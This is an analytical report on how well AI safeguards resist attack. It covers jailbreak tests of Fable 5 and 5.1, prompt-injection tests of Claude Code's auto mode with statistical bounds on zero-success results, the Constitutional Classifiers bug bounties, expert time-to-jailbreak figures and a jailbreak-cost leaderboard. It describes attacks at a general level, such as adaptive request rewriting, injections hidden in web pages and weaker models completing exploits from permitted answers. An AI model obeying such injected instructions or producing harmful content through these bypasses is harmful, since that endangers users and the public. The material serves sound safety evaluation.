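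The Firefox exploit deserves more weight than a single success usually would, because Opus 4.8 completes a Firefox exploit in only 8.8% of trials even without safeguards. An attacker who got equally far past Fable 5's safeguards would be using a model that succeeds in 88.4% of trials. It is unclear whether the same attack would work on Fable 5, because Fable 5 has a different probe and Anthropic does not report trying the attack. Trajectory Labs' result is compatible with the launch post's statement that nobody had yet jailbroken the production system on complex, realistic tasks, since the guarded Opus 4.8 was not the production system.

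The UK institute did attack Fable 5 itself, using manual and automated methods and help from cybersecurity experts. After about two more days, it had jailbreaks that sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task. It could not yet reliably get the model through a complete long task, and it was still modifying its attack when Anthropic released Fable 5. The institute warns that the time and effort it spent do not show how Fable 5's robustness compares with other models', because it had to adapt its methods substantially to long tasks. A team that already had the adapted methods might be faster.

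### Anthropic's aim of slow and costly attacks

These results are consistent with what Anthropic set out to do. Anthropic wrote at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. Its stated goal was to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. The system card adds that the classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by top red-teamers, and that Anthropic would update them quickly if somebody published a universal jailbreak. The company keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to help with detection.

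Judged by that goal, a partial break after two or three days of expert work is roughly what Anthropic had predicted. Trajectory Labs' experience especially supports the claim about the effort required. An attacker whose jailbreak works on only one task has to repeat the work for the next one, whereas a universal jailbreak only has to be found once and can then be passed on to others.

There is much less evidence for the claim about detection. The published tests measure whether the safeguards blocked attackers, not how long Anthropic's monitoring would have taken to notice an account that kept triggering blocks. Contracted testers and bounty participants had permission to keep trying. An ordinary attacker could lose the account after the first day, or could spread the work across several accounts, and the results don't show which is more likely. Anthropic soon had to respond to a real case,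 the reported bypass that led to US export controls and the June suspension. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

### Static and adaptive attacks on the same requests

Anthropic varied the attacker, the tasks and sometimes the target at the same time, so its tests cannot show how much an attacker gains by adapting. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used a fixed set of 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, child safety and cybersecurity. The attacker was an openly available model with its refusals removed. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies rated the answer harmful.

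The static attacks disguised each request in six fixed ways. Fable 5 gave a harmful answer in 17 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 393 of the 7,826 requests, or 5.02%. Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers in 0.17% of the static attempts and 8.52% of the adaptive ones.

The adaptive success rate against Fable 5 is more than a hundred times the static rate, but the two rates use different units. A static attempt is a single disguised request, while an adaptive attempt is a search that can include many requests. Counted by request, the static attacks succeeded on at most 17 of 7,826, or 0.22%. By that count, the adaptive attack was still about 23 times as effective. It also took little work, since most successes came within the first one or two revisions.

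Fable 5 also did better on cybersecurity, the subject its new safeguards cover, than the overall rates suggest. Under the strongest adaptive attack, it gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the cybersecurity requests, compared with 11.4% for Opus 4.8. This fits Anthropic's finding that the new safeguards make a large difference to cyber tasks. However, the study's judges read the answers without running any exploits, and the low rate is little evidence about the long tasks on which the UK institute was making progress.

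Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to the strongest adaptive attack was a tendency not to engage. In Franco's direct comparison of the models, Fable 5 returned some text in 56.1% of attempts, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got an answer, the attack succeeded at almost the same rate against both models, 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8.

A blocked request is still a failure for an attacker, so the lower overall rate is real protection. That protection depends on how broadly the classifiers block, and Anthropic has promised to narrow them to reduce false positives. If this unblocks requests that the model handles no better than Opus 4.8 does, some of the protection will be lost.

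The study later added Fable 5.1 and found it less robust overall than Fable 5. The biggest change was in a simple static attack, in which the attacker model rewrites each request once to make it more persuasive and never sees the reply. It succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The strongest adaptive attack did only slightly better against Fable 5.1, at 8.75%. A developer that tested only with fixed disguises would have missed a static attack that worked nearly as well as the strongest adaptive attack.

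It is unclear how much of this decline is due to the model itself, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 and did not repeat the Fable 5 tests with it. Both models stayed close to zero on cybersecurity. Across the two kinds of attack the study ran on both models, Fable 5 gave harmful answers in 0.28% of attempts and Fable 5.1 in 1.17%.

### Fable 5.1 and exploits that a weaker model finished

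Anthropic has kept the same arrangement for later versions. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), its announcement of the November release, again describes one underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the version open to everyone. Each release needs its own attack tests because the model changes and the probe has to change with it.

Fable 5.1 has more cyber capability for its safeguards to block than Fable 5 had. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model with safeguards off, built a working Firefox exploit in 245 of 250 trials (98.0%). Blocked requests to Fable 5.1 still go to Opus 4.8, so the gap on this test between the model without safeguards and its fallback has grown from about 80 percentage points to about 89.

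Anthropic again concludes, without reporting a measurement, that the public version gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The argument is weaker this time because Anthropic has changed what the safeguards allow. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, which will include some attackers, because Anthropic reasons that people with access to the source are more often defenders. Mythos 5.1 caused a crash in 78.7% of OSS-Fuzz trials, compared with the 61.5% Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.8. The full benchmark also involves writing an exploit, which triggers the classifiers, but a user who only asks Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code may well get better help than Opus 4.8 would give.

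The new attack tests used Fable 5.1 itself. It was about as robust as Fable 5 against Anthropic's automated attacker, on a revised set of tasks with eight runs per model. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and obtained useful information on two, both borderline. In a separate test with 24 vulnerable code files, Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes write inputs that demonstrated them, but never a working exploit.

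Anthropic does not count those demonstrations as breaks because its current policy permits them. Its rules for Fable 5 called for blocking exploit development, even when security professionals do it as part of their normal work, because the company could not yet limit access to people it knew to be legitimate. Finding a flaw in source code could also set off Fable 5's safeguards, but Fable 5.1 is supposed to help with that task. The same transcript could therefore count as a jailbreak of one version and as ordinary use of the next, so a drop in jailbreaks from one version to the next doesn't necessarily mean that attackers are getting less from the model.

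Anthropic and outside testers have also disagreed about individual cases. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. A disagreement over Fable 5.1 is better documented. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the model, sent more than 6,500 requests, and reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and accepted none of them as a break of the model's safeguards.

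According to Anthropic, the model found and fixed a vulnerability in one of the 11 sessions and gave defensive or educational help in the other ten. The policy allows both. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with the help of a less capable model. In three, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, which concerned a well-known 2021 vulnerability, Fable 5.1 did more of the work, and the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

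Anthropic's position is sensible if the question is whether the safeguards enforced the policy, since Fable 5.1 never produced a complete exploit by itself and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the real objective. But an attacker cares about whether Fable 5.1's contribution made the exploit possible, or at least quicker, and not about which model wrote the last part. A model can give uplift without breaking any rule if its permitted answers supply what the weaker model lacked.

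Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. It may be right, particularly about a vulnerability that people have written about since 2021, but it reports no test of this. A test would be simple. Trajectory Labs could give the weaker model the same tasks, with the same testers and a similar number of hours, but without any material from Fable 5.1. If the weaker model still produced the four exploits, then Fable 5.1 added little, but if it failed, then Fable 5.1 gave real help with an attack even though its safeguards worked exactly as Anthropic intended.

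## Claude Code's 0.00% attack success rate and what 720 trials can show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can run commands on a user's computer. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans. In this mode, the tool sends each action to a classifier instead of asking the user to approve it. The classifier blocks anything destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* quotes the result as 0.00%.

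The attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent reads while it works, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will obey it as if it came from the user. The test therefore measured the robustness of a safeguard, not a dangerous capability. Claude Code can send a private file to a stranger, and the test measured how often an outsider could make it do something like that. As with a zero on a capability evaluation, the reader has to infer from the failed attempts how likely the next one is to succeed.

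### What the testers ran

Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, one of the contractors that attacked the Fable safeguards. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm outside a test, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

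The same attacks sometimes succeeded against Codex, OpenAI's competing tool, so the zero did not come from a broken test. When Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer, the attacks succeeded in 137 of 720 trials (19.03%). With OpenAI's automatic reviewer on, they succeeded in 42 (5.83%), though this figure may be out of date because OpenAI updated the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published.

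The test is much less informative about what auto mode itself contributes. The attacks were developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. With auto mode off and no other safeguards added, they succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, there is about a 50% chance that 720 independent attempts would all fail even without auto mode.

A browser test in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives better evidence on this point because its attacks still worked on the unprotected models. The test had 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 6.04% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 5. With auto mode on, the rates fell to 0.09% and zero. Auto mode therefore stops attacks of this kind, although one got through against Fable 5, which had a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test.

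Before publication, an Anthropic staff member claimed more than the data showed, saying that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, quoted the remark and wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation.

### An upper bound for zero successes

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely it is that a tester will see nothing but failures. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

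(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With zero successes in 720 trials, the 95% upper bound on the true attack success rate is about 0.42%, or one success in 240 attempts. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would find at least one success more than 95% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.42% also depends on what we believed before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

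A simple approximation gives the bound without a calculator. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np is about 3 and the bound is roughly 3/n. Thirty failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to about 10%, and 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. No number of failures brings the bound down to zero, and even a success rate below the bound can matter to an attacker who targets thousands of users, since small chances add up over many attempts.

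The two decimal places in 0.00% are misleading. A single success in 720 trials would have raised the score to 0.14%, so no score between zero and 0.14% was possible.

### Ten tries at the same scenario

The 0.42% figure depends on the 720 attempts being independent, and they probably weren't, because Trajectory Labs used only 72 scenarios. If a model ignores a hidden instruction on the first try, it is more likely than usual to ignore it on the second.

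In the extreme case, the ten repeats of a scenario always agree. The other nine then add no information, n is really 72, and the bound rises to about 4.1%. For cases in between, survey statisticians use the within-scenario correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when repeats are independent and 1 when they always agree. With m repeats of each scenario, the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

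With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, and 720 attempts are worth about 131.

| Within-scenario correlation | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (repeats independent) | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 (repeats always agree) | 72 | 4.1% |

The middle row is approximate because the exact bound depends on how the chance of success varies across scenarios. We cannot tell from the test which row to use. When every attempt fails, the repeats agree perfectly, but independent repeats with a tiny success rate would also agree.

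We can roughly estimate the correlation between attacks on the same scenario from tests in which a few attacks worked. In the browser test without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, all in ten of the 110 scenarios. If the successes had been independent, we would expect them in about 26 scenarios. The correlation was between about 0.2 and 0.7, depending on how the 29 successes were divided among the ten scenarios. That test used a different product and different scenarios, but it makes a correlation of 0.5 a more plausible guess than zero for the Trajectory Labs test, and a bound of around 2% more plausible than 0.42%.

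Testing three models does not help much either. It brings the total to 2,160 failed attempts, but all three models faced the same 72 scenarios, and each model needs its own bound. The scenarios may also resemble one another. If they were variations on only ten ideas, and all variations on an idea succeeded or failed together, the bound would be about 26%. Anthropic does not report how many separate ideas the scenarios contain.

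Repeats are still useful for finding attacks that work only occasionally. But a tester limited to 720 runs would get the lowest bound by writing 720 different scenarios, if that is practical, and running each once.

### Attacks from outside the tested pool

These bounds, including the 4.1%, apply only to attacks from the same pool as those tested. More runs would lower the bound for that pool, but a real attacker can try attacks from outside it.

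In late August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger ran a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026).

The sample was tiny, with five tries for each of three variants, but luck does not explain the difference. If each try had only a 0.42% chance of success, the chance of three or more successes in five would be less than one in a million. The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Trajectory Labs measured an average over 72 scenarios prepared against an older model. Rehberger's attack was not among them, and he aimed it at this particular feature.

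Rehberger's 60 to 80% is no better an estimate of how often attacks on auto mode succeed in general, because researchers tend to publish the attacks that work. Crosley notes that Rehberger himself warned against reading it that way. For a user, though, one reliable attack may matter more than the average, because an attacker who has found it has no reason to use ones that fail.

An attack like that could even have come from the same pool of scenarios. Suppose 1% of the scenarios the testers might have written would succeed every time. A random sample of 72 would miss all of them nearly half the time, and the reported success rate would be zero.

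Crosley reports that Willison later agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection. Trajectory Labs set out to test prompt injection, so it is fair to say that the attack should not count against its test. But that also means the bound never applied to this attack, and a user whose computer runs an attacker's code is harmed whatever the attack is called.

Anthropic's system card, published a few days after Rehberger's write-up, shows more clearly how much the choice of attacks matters. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, against Opus 5 with probes that look for injected instructions. These probes are one of auto mode's two layers. The attacker succeeded in 0.39% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same scenarios, it succeeded in 18.21% of attempts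 and at least once in each.

The rate rose more than forty-fold against the stronger attacker, although the model, the safeguard and the scenarios stayed the same. The lower rate came from 8,000 attempts, so a narrow margin of error would have seemed justified, but it would not have helped predict the higher rate. The models' ranking also changed, with Fable 5.1 doing worse than Opus 5 against the weaker attacker, at 2.05%, but better against the stronger one, at 12.80%.

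Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test, and real attackers rarely know their target so well or get 200 attempts. So 18.21% probably overstates the attack success rate ordinary users would face. But Anthropic also warns in the system card that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and the 72 scenarios were a fixed set.

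The attacks may have been an easy test for these models. A separate Gray Swan benchmark uses attacks that people had submitted to public competitions. The models those people had targeted typically did worse on it than other models, because the attacks were often specific to a particular model. Anthropic leaves the targeted models out of its comparison for this reason. The same reasoning suggests that attacks developed against Opus 4.7 would be an easier test of Opus 5 than attacks developed against Opus 5 itself.

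Anthropic's announcement of auto mode also includes scores above zero. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had improved it. In another study, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. These studies tested only whether the classifier would block a harmful action, whereas an injection succeeds only if the model also attempts one, so their miss rates should be higher than an injection's success rate. The results also support Anthropic's main argument for the change, that auto mode is safer than a person clicking "yes" all day. The evidence for that claim is much better than the evidence that auto mode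 stops prompt injection, which is a much stronger claim.

### Anthropic's reply

According to Constantin, Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed and had not responded publicly by the beginning of September. Crosley, who relies on Rehberger's write-up, adds that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative". Anthropic described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access.

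The reply is consistent with the announcement, which had warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. It is less consistent with claims of having mitigated every attack, and Rehberger thought that Anthropic was sending mixed messages. Crosley finds the reply honest but thinks Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property of the product. His objection is the stronger one, because 0.00% describes how auto mode did on 72 particular scenarios, and people tend to leave out the scenarios when they repeat the figure.

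Anthropic released updates in early September that reduced what auto mode approves by itself. Anthropic did not claim in the release notes that the changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

### What to report alongside a zero

A report of zero should state how many distinct scenarios the testers used, how often they repeated each one, the upper bound that follows, and how they chose the attacks. Anthropic's announcement gives all of these except the upper bound. A complete report could read: "No attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each, which gives a 95% upper bound on the attack success rate of between 0.4% and 4.1%, depending on how closely the repeats agree. The attacks were developed against an older model, and the bound does not cover attacks designed for this one."

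## What "no universal jailbreak found" meant for Anthropic's classifiers

The attacks on Claude Code's auto mode came from a prepared set, but people who can revise their attacks as they go may also fail. Anthropic has twice announced that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, produced no universal jailbreak for its Constitutional Classifiers. It built these classifiers to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it now runs blocking classifiers for chemical and biological misuse on all its recent frontier models. Ten days after the first announcement, in February 2025, Anthropic reported that somebody had found a universal jailbreak.

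### How the classifiers screen a conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may discuss, such as high-school chemistry, and what it may not, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and replies for both categories. Other programs translate and reword these examples or add known styles of jailbreak, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new threat, the company can edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

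The first version had two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's prompt. The output classifier read the answer as the model wrote it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the answer stopped there.

A stricter classifier threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions. For the first bounty, Anthropic set up a prototype so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. A classifier that blocked everything would withstand any amount of red-teaming, so a red-teaming result means little without the refusal rate.

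Anthropic could hardly have sold the prototype. It also built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. But those prompts were static, and the bounty participants who found no universal jailbreak were testing the prototype, not this version.

### The private bounty and the public demonstration

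Anthropic ran the private bounty for two months through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and gave them ten forbidden questions. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports met that standard, although nine contained answers to more than six questions. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had learned to exploit the grading. When the answers had to be as detailed as those of the model without safeguards, no report covered more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

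An attacker who gets full answers to six questions out of ten may still fail to make a weapon, because making one takes many steps and a person without training cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one. If a process has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of a full answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, since real steps are not independent and partial answers also help, but it shows why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks.

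One report did seem to answer all ten questions. Anthropic traced this to a deployment bug that let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it, and did not count the report as a classifier failure. That is fair in a paper about classifiers, but the bug would have been as useful to an attacker as a classifier failure.

It is uncertain how many hours participants spent trying to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic usually cites "over 3,000 hours", while Sharma and colleagues' mean estimate is 4,720, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They counted the blocks of time in which each participant used the system, then calibrated the total against participants' own reports. They warn that relying on these reports may have made the estimate too high.

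Anthropic published these results on 3 February 2025 and on the same day opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had used a universal jailbreak.

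The result still seemed to be zero on 9 February, when Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote that, after an estimated 3,700 hours, somebody had passed all eight levels but nobody had found a universal jailbreak, in a message quoted by the technology news site The Decoder (2025). The demonstration closed the next day. Anthropic's final estimate of the effort was still about 3,700 hours, so within a few days the company had reported both zero universal jailbreaks and one for roughly the same number of hours.

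If we treat each hour as an independent trial, zero successes in 3,000 hours is consistent with a rate of up to about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. One in 3,700 hours is well within that limit, which makes the outcome less surprising. The private bounty had shown only that universal jailbreaks were rare for people like its participants.

The two tests differed in more than the hours participants spent. In the demonstration, participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas those in the private bounty usually got feedback once and could then resubmit. Anthropic does not state which version of the classifiers it put online, so the online system may also have been easier to break.

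Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. A real attacker would have to test an answer by following its instructions. Anthropic would also normally investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix the weaknesses those users found, but it made no changes during the demonstration. On the other hand, a real attacker has no seven-day deadline and may have a stronger motive than a $20,000 prize.

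### The January 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign that followed further attacks on the first version. An answer can look harmless without its question, so the redesign replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads both together. This increased computation by 50%. To reduce computation, the final version uses the two-stage arrangement that Anthropic later applied to Fable 5's cyber safeguard. A probe that needs little computation passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system combines their scores.

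In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of requests, so its robustness cannot come from refusing nearly everything. By comparison, the 2025 prototype refused 44%.

Anthropic ran bounties on four designs, and each bounty had eight target questions. In the table, a jailbreak is universal only if it got the model to answer all eight with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. A vulnerability is high-risk only if it got the model to answer at least six.

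| Design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, states that no red-teamer had "yet" discovered a universal jailbreak.

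That zero depends on how "universal jailbreak" is defined. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define it as a jailbreak that works on a majority of the target questions. By that definition the final version had one, which worked on six of the eight questions. The stricter count is defensible, because an attacker who lacks two essential answers may be stuck, but a reader who sees only "no universal jailbreak" would not expect a jailbreak that worked on three quarters of the questions.

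The zero is also weak evidence that the final version is better than the oldest design. The oldest design had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 in 198,000 queries and have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none. At the oldest design's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, we would expect 3.7 and have about a 12% chance of seeing one or none.

These calculations assume independent queries and similar testers. Anthropic changed the rules for the last two designs, raising the maximum reward to $35,000, paying relatively more for universal jailbreaks and giving participants practice questions with the grading criteria. It also replaced half the target questions. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

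Combining the three designs that use the exchange classifier gives stronger evidence for it. Together they had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest design's rate.

The two-stage system without a probe gives the strongest reason not to rely on a bounty's zero. Participants sent it nearly three times as many queries as they sent the final version and found no universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report no comparable expert test of the final version.

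On 17 February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a new automated method for generating universal jailbreaks. After that, readers could no longer take figures like those from January as showing how well a safeguard would withstand the best available attacks.

The January figures remain an accurate record of what happened. People with direct programming access to the model, a reward of up to $35,000 and the methods they knew at the time did not get all eight answers in about 1,700 hours. Someone with more time, better tools or a later start could do better without contradicting that record. After the Fable 5 bounty, Anthropic worded its claim more carefully, calling that model's cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

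### How long experts need

Red-teamers can avoid some of the problems with zero scores by reporting how long a successful attack took, much as laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist specified tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) does this. By December 2025 the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, so a yes-or-no result would have been the same for all of them.

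An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model. Finding one in another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute does not name either model.

The time needed for a jailbreak can vary nearly as much within a single model. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. Developers put most of their effort into biology, and some safeguards cover only biology. A claim that a model is hard to jailbreak should therefore specify the kind of harm, since a good result on biology is little evidence that the model is protected against misuse for fraud.

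The institute also compared recent models from two companies and found that biological jailbreaks took 30 minutes for one and about five hours for the other. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, models' scores on science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in safeguards.

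Fewer figures of this kind have appeared in 2026, and most of them, like the institute's times for Fable 5, concern cyberattacks. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a post on the blog of the security vendor Penligent, cites OpenAI's system card as stating that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These times are not comparable to the five or seven hours for biology because the tasks and the standard for success were different.

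### What hours leave out

Time is a useful measure because it reflects how much effort an attack takes. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break will put off many people who would have spent ten minutes on it, and it gives the developer longer to notice attackers. Davies nevertheless calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the institute is working on better ones.

The 40-fold difference does not show that discovering an attack had become 40 times as hard. The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the time somebody else spent discovering it. The seven-hour attack was new. If it became public and the developer did not fix the flaw, the next person might also need only minutes. The comparison is still informative, because the same easy attack evidently did not work on the second model.

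The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to find a jailbreak, though it gives no estimate. A safeguard that takes experts seven hours to break may therefore give strong protection against novices, but not against a group that can hire experts.

Total hours can also overstate how thoroughly a group searched. The 1,736 hours in the January bounty are close to a year of full-time work for one person, but the participants probably repeated much of one another's early work. If a jailbreak takes one person 30 hours to find, a hundred people who each stop after 17 hours will not find it. The mean estimate for the first bounty works out to about 26 hours per active participant, and the average in the public demonstration was about 11. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest design in the table reported spending an average of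 27 hours on each. Bounty reports would be more informative if they gave the longest individual efforts as well as the total.

The hours spent searching for a jailbreak also don't measure how much it degrades the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, both of a kind that had worked against the first classifiers. One reduced the model's GPQA score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other only to 49%.

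Red-teamers also reuse methods from earlier models, so the time a team records for one model leaves out the months it spent building those methods. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, the institute's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods too. Developers also draw on past work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested it against jailbreaks from previous rounds and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

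Automation makes expert hours harder to interpret, because a person may spend an afternoon starting a search that then runs on thousands of chips. OpenAI reported that its own automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. A thousand of those chips could do that in about a month. Nobody has published a conversion rate between chip hours and expert hours. If Penligent's account is right, a small team of specialists still found universal jailbreaks that OpenAI's safeguards did not stop, so even a very large number of chip hours doesn't guarantee that a search covers the right attacks.

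A red-team report could put expert labor and computing on a common scale by giving the cost of the successful attack in money, along with the cost of repeating it now that the method exists. The second figure would often be much lower. Both would need a date, because the cost of building an AI system with a given level of ability has historically fallen quickly. An automated attack that only a large company can afford this year may be affordable for a much smaller group in a few years.

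## Three public rankings that measure how easily safeguards break

In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI published estimates of what it costs to break the safeguards of four leading models. Two other public rankings appeared in December. One gives the chance that a single attack succeeds, and the other combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. Each ranking tests models from many companies in the same way, so readers no longer have to rely on each company's account of its own safeguards. But a system can do well on one ranking and badly on another.

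### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Twenty-three of them carry the harmful request, and the other 44 change its form, add to it or follow it up. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which FAR.AI tried 1,500. It drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

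The attacks had to get answers to 360 harmful requests, called attacker goals, with 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that outside experts reviewed to check that they had little legitimate use. The other half state a harmful aim openly.

Trying every combination on every goal would have taken 540,000 tests per model, so FAR.AI used a three-stage filter. It first tested each combination on eight goals per area and kept it for that area if it worked on at least four. It then tested the remaining combinations on 24 new goals and kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, it tested those on all 72 goals and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

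| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the red-teamer | Estimated price of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI also ran a benign test, in which it asked each model for each goal directly ten times and counted the goal if any of the ten answers was harmful. Fable 5 gave harmful answers to none of the 360 goals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro to one each, and Grok 4.5 to 15. Sol and Gemini therefore had the same near-zero score until they were attacked.

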